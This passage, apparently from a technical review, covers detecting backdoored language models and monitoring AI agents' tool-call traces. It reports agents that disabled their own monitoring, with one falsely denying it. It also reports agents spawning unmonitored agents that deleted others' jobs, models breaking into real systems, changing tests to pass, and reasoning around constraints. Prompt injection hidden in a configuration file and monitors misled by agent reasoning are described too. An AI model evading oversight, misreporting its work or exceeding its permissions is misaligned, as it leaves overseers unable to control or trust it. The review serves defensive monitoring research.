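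The method's best version for testing images one at a time averaged 0.93. The next best defence, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the network's answer stays unusually constant. Two other versions of the new method averaged 0.91 and 0.89, so its advantage does not depend on choosing the best version, although both did worse than STRIP on one of the four data sets. A version that compared all the test images with one another averaged 0.97, which also suggests that batches help.

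These ratings are somewhat inflated for both STRIP and the new method, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the new method averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best alternative. Weak backdoors may explain part of this drop, because no defence can score above 0.65 against a backdoor that works only 30% of the time.

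The language-model tests used backdoors that made the model reply with a hostile phrase. The trigger was either a fixed tag in the prompt or a biography that implied the user was a software engineer. The table shows areas under the ROC curve.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Multivariate distance | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
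| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The biography result is the most impressive, because there is no fixed phrase to look for and the multivariate distance did little better than guessing. But each test had only 313 harmless prompts. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could have a false alarm rate of about 1%, which is far too high if misbehaviour is rare.

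The method is also slow. It took about 26 seconds per prompt on the Llama model, so a service with a million requests a day would need about 300 of the processors used in the test, running around the clock. In the image tests, an eighth of the usual number of parameter changes gave nearly the same accuracy, so the method could be made faster. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector with a low threshold first and checking only its alarms with the slower method. This would greatly reduce the computation, but the slower method would never be applied to attacks that the first detector missed, and there could be many of these with a backdoor like the biography one.

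The operator also needs examples that the model is known to have handled normally. In one test, fifty trusted images were enough to get an ROC area of 0.99. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the area for that version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger barely changed the area.

### What planted backdoors can show

Researchers test methods of mechanistic anomaly detection on planted backdoors because they know exactly which inputs trigger them. Christiano argued that any such method should be able to detect these backdoors. A method that fails this test is therefore unlikely to be very useful, but one that passes may still miss faults that nobody planted.

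Jenner and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor has been trained on many examples of the bad behaviour, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is a model that behaves well throughout training and first misbehaves when it has the chance to succeed. Training on the bad behaviour may build a separate mechanism that is easy to detect. In the Gemma test with the tag, the multivariate distance's ROC area rose from 0.78 to 0.94 as the number of training examples grew from 1,024 to 4,096. This suggests, though only indirectly, that behaviour the model never showed in training could be harder to detect.

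A fault that arises in ordinary training may also be present in the trusted data. For example, language models can learn to flatter people because human raters prefer flattering answers, perhaps without noticing. If the trusted answers already contain flattery, it becomes part of the baseline, as does the activity of an intruder who was already in a system when its baseline was recorded.

Christiano suggests more natural tests, in which a language model makes a character in a story answer a question wrongly. The model may do this because it doesn't know the answer or because it is representing the character as ignorant. The output is the same in both cases, and nobody trained the model to have two mechanisms. EleutherAI tested another fault that nobody had planted, in which small alterations to images fool a classifier. The multivariate distance had an ROC area of about 0.8 on a standard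 classifier but did no better than chance on one that resists such alterations.

There is little comparable evidence for functional attribution. Keenan and colleagues found that it could separate the characters in EleutherAI's models, but they used the arithmetic tasks, on which activation detectors already did well. A test on Llama's population questions would be more informative.

### Classifiers trained on known bad behaviour

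An operator who has examples of bad behaviour can train a classifier on the activations from those examples, as a counterpart to signature detection. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. It learns from the labelled examples which direction in activation space indicates bad behaviour, information that the multivariate distance lacks.

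*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe with detectors that train only on safe data. The paper's own detectors are designed to ignore irrelevant directions. They convert the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, sort the safe examples into clusters, and score a new input using only a small share of the features. In the simplified example with S at 0.01, if Bob's whole shift lay within 200 of the 4,096 numbers and the detector used only those, the ROC area would rise from 0.62 to about 0.91.

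| Model | Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | Better of Chen's two detectors | Multivariate distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.919 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 0.756 |

The probe was better on every model, and a small difference in ROC area can mean a large difference in false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a detector that catches 90% of unsafe inputs has a false alarm rate of about 2% with an ROC area of 0.99, and about 24% with an area of 0.92.

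Min and colleagues found a similar gap for jailbreaks. An existing classifier had an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.99 in three of four tests. It beat their detector by an average of 0.16 on Llama 3 and 0.03 on the largest model. But the classifier needed separate training for each model and each type of attack, and it used at least 65 times as much computation per prompt.

A classifier can still miss kinds of harm that were absent from its training data, and Chen and colleagues note that new jailbreaks appear regularly. In the Alice and Bob experiments, the misconception classifier performed unevenly on faults that differed from its training examples. On Mistral, it scored 0.91 for city populations but 0.41 for addition, which is worse than guessing. The same approach had worked much better in earlier research on models with planted backdoors.

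It therefore makes sense to use a classifier for known problems and an anomaly detector for the rest, as most intrusion-detection products do. Even a few labelled examples can improve the anomaly detector. Chen and colleagues found that unsafe inputs fell mostly into a few of the clusters. When they adjusted each cluster's scores using labels for about 1% of the data, their detectors became nearly as good as possible on this test. If an anomaly alarm reveals a new kind of misbehaviour, the operator can add that case to the classifier's training data, much as an analyst writes a signature for new malware.

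## Monitoring the actions of AI agents

A company that uses a language model through an API usually cannot see the model's activations, but if the model works as an agent, the company can record its actions. An agent reads files, queries databases and sends emails by calling tools, and software between the agent and the tools can log every call. An agent trace is the ordered record of these calls and their results.

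A trace has nearly the same fields as Denning's audit record. Suppose a customer-service agent refunds an order.

| Field | What the monitor records |
|---|---|
| Subject | The agent, and the customer for whom it acts |
| Action | A call to the "issue refund" tool |
| Object | Order 4417 |
| Exception condition | An error message, if the refund exceeds a limit |
| Resource usage | Processing time, tokens and money spent |
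| Time stamp | 14:02:31 |

The subject is harder to identify than in Denning's example of the user Smith, because an agent acts for somebody else and may start other agents to do part of the work. The action can also be uninformative, because many coding agents do most of their work through a single tool that runs whatever command they write. The action is then recorded as "run command" whether the agent lists a folder or erases it.

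*AgentSpy* (2026) describes running the agent in a small virtual machine and watching its system calls from outside. An agent can word a command to delete a file in many ways, but the operating system receives much the same request each time. System calls show little about the purpose of an action, so a monitor probably needs records of both tool calls and system calls. It should also keep the reads. *AgentSpy* mentions that comparisons of tool calls often ignore reads because they leave the system unchanged, but an agent that copies payroll files into its own context may do harm without changing anything.

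The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines execution anomaly detection as finding departures from an agent's normal or expected behaviour. These can differ, because normal behaviour comes from past traces, while expected behaviour may come from somebody's idea of what the agent should do.

### Learning the normal order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from past traces. One of the test agents advises patients on which hospital department to visit. It fetches a list of valid symptom words, asks a triage tool to recommend departments, and then collects a checklist from each recommended department.

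For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, the agent needs the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists and may fetch them in either order. With 18 departments there are 306 ordered pairs, so a detector that memorised whole sequences would flag many harmless sequences because they were new.

TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels. It starts from the earliest position at which each tool appears in the past traces, then adjusts the levels until they fit every trace. The symptom list is on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and all the departments on level 3. TraceAegis then splits each trace into units that pass through the levels in order. The patient's trace becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. The baseline needs only 18 such units to cover every combination of departments.

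Next, a language model summarises the conditions in which each unit occurred. If one past patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule for that unit lists both symptoms.

A new trace has to pass two checks in TraceAegis. First, every unit in the trace must have appeared before. Then a language model checks whether the conditions match the rule, so that "chest discomfort" can count as "chest pain". Unlike DeepLog, TraceAegis doesn't calculate probabilities, so the operator has no threshold to adjust if there are too many alarms.

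The team tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each agent had 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal traces, the sequence of calls was new, for example because a tool's response contained a malicious instruction. In the other half, the sequence was familiar but didn't fit the circumstances, as when the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry. For comparison, the team had language models judge the traces without TraceAegis.

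The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates. The published accuracy figures are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces.

| Agent and language model | Model alone: detected | Model alone: false alarms | TraceAegis: detected | TraceAegis: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2.0% | 97% | 7.7% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5.0% | 96% | 3.3% |
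| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 2.3% | 93% | 6.0% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 4.0% | 93% | 7.0% |
| Purchasing, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 4.7% | 86% | 1.0% |

TraceAegis detected far more anomalies in every case, but it also raised more false alarms in three of the five cases. On the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 new sequences whichever language model it used. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences in the wrong circumstances, depending on the language model, because that check relies on the model's judgement.

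The method depends on splitting the traces into units. Without this step, the F1 score with GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50, below the 0.67 that flagging every trace would have scored.

The test closest to real use took place at a technology company, where a red team attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent's work always follows the same five stages. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had checked its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 path anomalies, or 94%. This is good evidence that it can protect an agent with a fixed routine, but the paper gives no false alarm rate for this test, and the attacks took place in a sandbox.

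Two of the design choices could help an attacker. First, the language model that compares conditions is instructed to accept extra items as long as at least one pair matches, so a strange request might pass if it accompanies an ordinary one. Second, new traces can add permitted sequences to the baseline but cannot remove any, so a single bad trace in the training data remains acceptable until somebody rebuilds the baseline.

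### Training on constructed errors

In *TrajAD*, by contrast, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on examples of agents going wrong. Such examples are scarce, so the team made them from 34,436 traces of agents correctly doing 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and web browsing. For each trace, software inserted an error at one step, usually not an early one. A language model then wrote the rest of the trace as if the agent had carried on from there.

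The errors were of three types. The agent might fail at the task through bad reasoning or a wrong tool call, waste effort by repeating steps, or carry on when the task was impossible or already complete. Because the software inserted each error, it could label the position automatically. This produced 31,742 faulty traces, each paired with its correct original. People who reviewed 500 of the traces agreed with the labelled type of error in 96% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

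The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to detect whether a trace contains an error and locate the first one. They compared the fine-tuned model with four small models that had not been trained for this task.

| Model | Precision | Detection rate | Error correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 68% | 28% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69% | 65% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 79% | 69% | 6% |
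| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 70% | 6% |
| TrajAD | 83% | 82% | 54% |

Models often named the right step without identifying what was wrong there, so for the last column the team also required the model's description of the error to resemble the true one.

Locating the error lets the agent go back to the step before it and try again instead of repeating the whole task. This works if the agent is editing a copy of a program, but not if it has already sent an email.

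TrajAD also performed fairly well on an unfamiliar kind of task. One version was trained without traces of agents acting in simulated physical environments, then tested on such traces. Its F1 score was 0.83, almost the same as with full training, but it located only 38% of the errors, compared with 53% for the fully trained version.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models of any size fail to locate errors. The largest model they tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show how well a leading model of 2026 would perform. Another weakness is that software inserted the errors, and a detector may learn patterns specific to that software.

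Of the two detectors, only TraceAegis models normal behaviour alone, though it uses a language model for some general knowledge about which conditions are similar. TrajAD is a classifier trained on labelled errors and, like other such classifiers, is weak against kinds of error that its examples do not cover. TraceAegis can catch an attack that nobody has anticipated, but only if the attack changes the order or circumstances of the tool calls.

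A baseline for one agent is also of little use for another. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs separate templates for each scenario. It also cites a detector that learned from 35,000 synthetic traces but flagged 66.7% of harmless traces.

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, ten of which are harmful. These figures are assumptions, because the true base rate for a large service is very hard to establish. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of TraceAegis's lowest rate in the table.

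The detector then raises 9 real alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so by Bayes' theorem fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each trace takes ten minutes to read, reading the traces for all the alarms would take 21 people the whole working day.

A second, slower check of each alarm makes the work manageable. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain, and one person can read them in three hours. The system then misses one more session a day on average, which lowers the overall detection rate to 81%.

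This result depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Suppose that 100 of the first check's 1,000 false alarms come from sessions that the second check also wrongly flags, perhaps because a user is writing a novel about a burglar. All of these 100 false alarms then remain, along with 1% of the other 900, for a total of 109.

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
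| First check alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check, independent errors | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Second check repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 8 | 109 | 7% |
| Second check always agrees with the first | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The last row is possible even if the second check flags only 1% of all harmless sessions, because the first check's false alarms make up only 0.1% of those sessions. An operator therefore has to test the second check on the first check's false alarms, since a test on ordinary sessions could give misleadingly good results.

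Shared misses are most harmful when two detectors run in parallel and either can raise the alarm. If each detector misses 10% of harmful sessions, together they miss only 1% when their misses are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same sessions. In the latter case, the second detector adds only false alarms.

The meaning of a false alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. If a detector judges each action separately and a session has 200 actions, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action means that about 18% of harmless sessions raise at least one alarm, if the errors are independent. To keep the rate at 0.1% per session, the detector could flag only about five in every million harmless actions.

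### What the laboratories have reported

The developers of the leading models already monitor agents on a large scale, mostly with language models told what to look for. These monitors work more like very flexible signature detectors than like detectors that compare activity with a baseline of normal behaviour. They still have the same base-rate problem, because when harmful actions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alerts false.

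In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an account of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To look for similar cases, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

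Even a filter that removed 98% of the transcripts left millions, too many for people to read. The search shows how rare serious cases can be, although the transcripts came from tests and training as well as ordinary work. It could also find only what its two stages could recognise. An earlier, much smaller search missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the agents had internet access.

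Routine monitoring produces fewer cases. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's report, a second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 traces a week to human reviewers, which is a reasonable workload. But outsiders cannot calculate the precision without knowing how many of the 50 are real problems, and the number of alarms may be small because the monitors cover little of the traffic.

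The review suggests that this was partly true. The monitors examined all of some kinds of agent traffic, but only 25% of the important tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. The security incidents all happened in the traffic monitored at 0.2%. If a monitor samples whole sessions at that rate and ten sessions a day are harmful, it will examine a harmful one about every 50 days. If it samples individual requests, a harmful session with 500 requests has a 63% chance of having at least one examined, but that request may look innocent without the rest of the session. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

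Google DeepMind's prototype monitor has analysed about a million tasks by coding agents. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the flagged events came from an agent misunderstanding its goal or being too eager to achieve it, with no hostile intent.

OpenAI offers monitoring to customers who build agents on its models. *Misalignment monitoring*, its instructions for these customers, warns that a flag only means somebody should review the agent's actions. The monitor can stop some conversations, but it checks actions only after they happen, so a harmful one may already be complete. It also doesn't cover requests made through one of OpenAI's older interfaces. To prevent an unwanted large payment or deletion, a customer still needs a person to approve such actions beforehand.

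These reports show that monitoring agents at this scale is feasible. They give hardly any evidence about baselines of normal tool calls, and TraceAegis's trial on one agent with a fixed routine is still the most relevant test.

### Tasks that vary and copies that agree

A web server does much the same work every day, but a general-purpose agent may repair a program in one session and plan a holiday in the next. Deleting 500 files is alarming in most sessions but correct when the user has asked for a clean-up. The baseline therefore has to depend on the user's request, or the operator has to group sessions by task and fit a baseline to each group. Narrow groups have less data, and the agent will keep receiving tasks that belong to none of them.

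Comparing each agent with its peers, as operators do with similar servers, works badly when the peers are copies of one model. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target in all four separate runs of the same test. If a monitor had compared these runs with one another, none would have stood out.

A different model may be a better standard of comparison. Anthropic replayed its incidents from points just before a harmful action and had other Claude models generate the next step. On one transcript, the original model avoided the harmful action about 23% of the time, while two others avoided it every time. But on another transcript, three models almost never avoided it, including one of the two that always had on the first. Different models from the same developer may share faults, so models from other developers would probably be a safer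 choice, although this experiment did not test any.

Shared faults give the defender one advantage, because a pattern found in one trace is likely to appear in others from the same model. Once analysts understand one case, they can search stored records for more.

The monitor is often a language model, sometimes from the same family as the agent. The agent's reasoning can mislead it. In one of the incidents, the agent repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were only a simulation. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when given only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, without the agent's reasoning.

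Removing the reasoning can also make the monitor miss harm. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the agent had not described it in its reasoning, because it was not obvious from the tool calls alone. Since the monitor misses different things with and without the reasoning, it would make sense to run both versions and raise an alarm if either flags the trace, although this would produce more false alarms.

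### Misconduct in the baseline

Any bad habit that an agent learns in training, such as flattery or sometimes changing a failing test to make it pass, is part of the baseline from the first day.

A bad habit need not be very common to escape anomaly detection. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it, and for its recent models the share was mostly between 2% and 3%. If an agent did this equally often in use, a baseline fitted to its sessions would give the behaviour a probability of 2% or 3%, far too high to trigger an alarm set to flag one session in 1,000. An anomaly detector might pick up an increase in the behaviour, but it could not identify the behaviour as wrong.

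One remedy is to have people check the sessions before fitting the baseline. To be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains misconduct, they would have to review about 3,000 random sessions without finding any misconduct. They would also have to be able to recognise it.

Another method is to compare the agent's actions with its instructions. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), extracts rules from an agent's prompts and checks whether its traces follow them. On 424 traces from simulated customer service for telecoms, shops and airlines, it found violations that a check of the final result had missed. An agent might, for example, give a customer the correct refund but skip the identity check. The method needs no record of normal behaviour, so it can detect bad behaviour even when it is routine, but it can only find breaches of written rules.

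Known faults can supply further rules. *AgentGuard* (2026) starts from coding-agent traces in which reviewers have marked one abnormal action, and records the context, the action and the outcome. In its example, an agent told to fix a bug without changing the tests changes a test anyway. A rule that forbids this works like a signature and will catch the same fault in every copy of the agent, however common the fault is.

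### Agents that can change the record

Unlike a failing disk, an AI agent with permission to change software may be able to alter, switch off or avoid its own monitoring, sometimes in the course of ordinary work.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two such cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. The agents weakened safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks. They had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI said that the behavior might be harmless persistence with a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The motive makes little difference to the monitor's designer, since the record has a gap either way.

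An agent can also go unmonitored without tampering with the monitoring. In a case from Anthropic's risk report, an agent following old instructions started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and no monitor covered any of them. One of these agents deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. According to rud.is, the company learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

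SRI's early intrusion detectors ran on separate workstations partly to prevent tampering, and the same precaution makes sense when monitoring AI agents. TraceAegis uses records from a gateway, a program that passes messages between the agent and its tools. If the agent has no permission to change the gateway and no other route to the tools, it cannot call a tool without leaving a record. AgentSpy's virtual machine has a similar benefit.

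The operator can also treat inactivity as an anomaly. If an agent normally makes 40 tool calls an hour, at random times, the chance of none in 15 minutes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Real agents pause for long calculations and for people to reply, so this alarm would need a longer interval in practice. Comparing two independent counts is more reliable. If the database received 212 queries from an agent and the gateway recorded only 180, 32 queries bypassed the gateway, and the operator should find out how.

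Separate records don't help if the agent learns to behave in ways that the monitor misses. This could happen if a developer penalised a model in training whenever a monitor raised an alarm, because the model could escape the penalty either by avoiding misconduct or by hiding it from the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the monitor for its riskier training tasks to avoid rewarding evasion.
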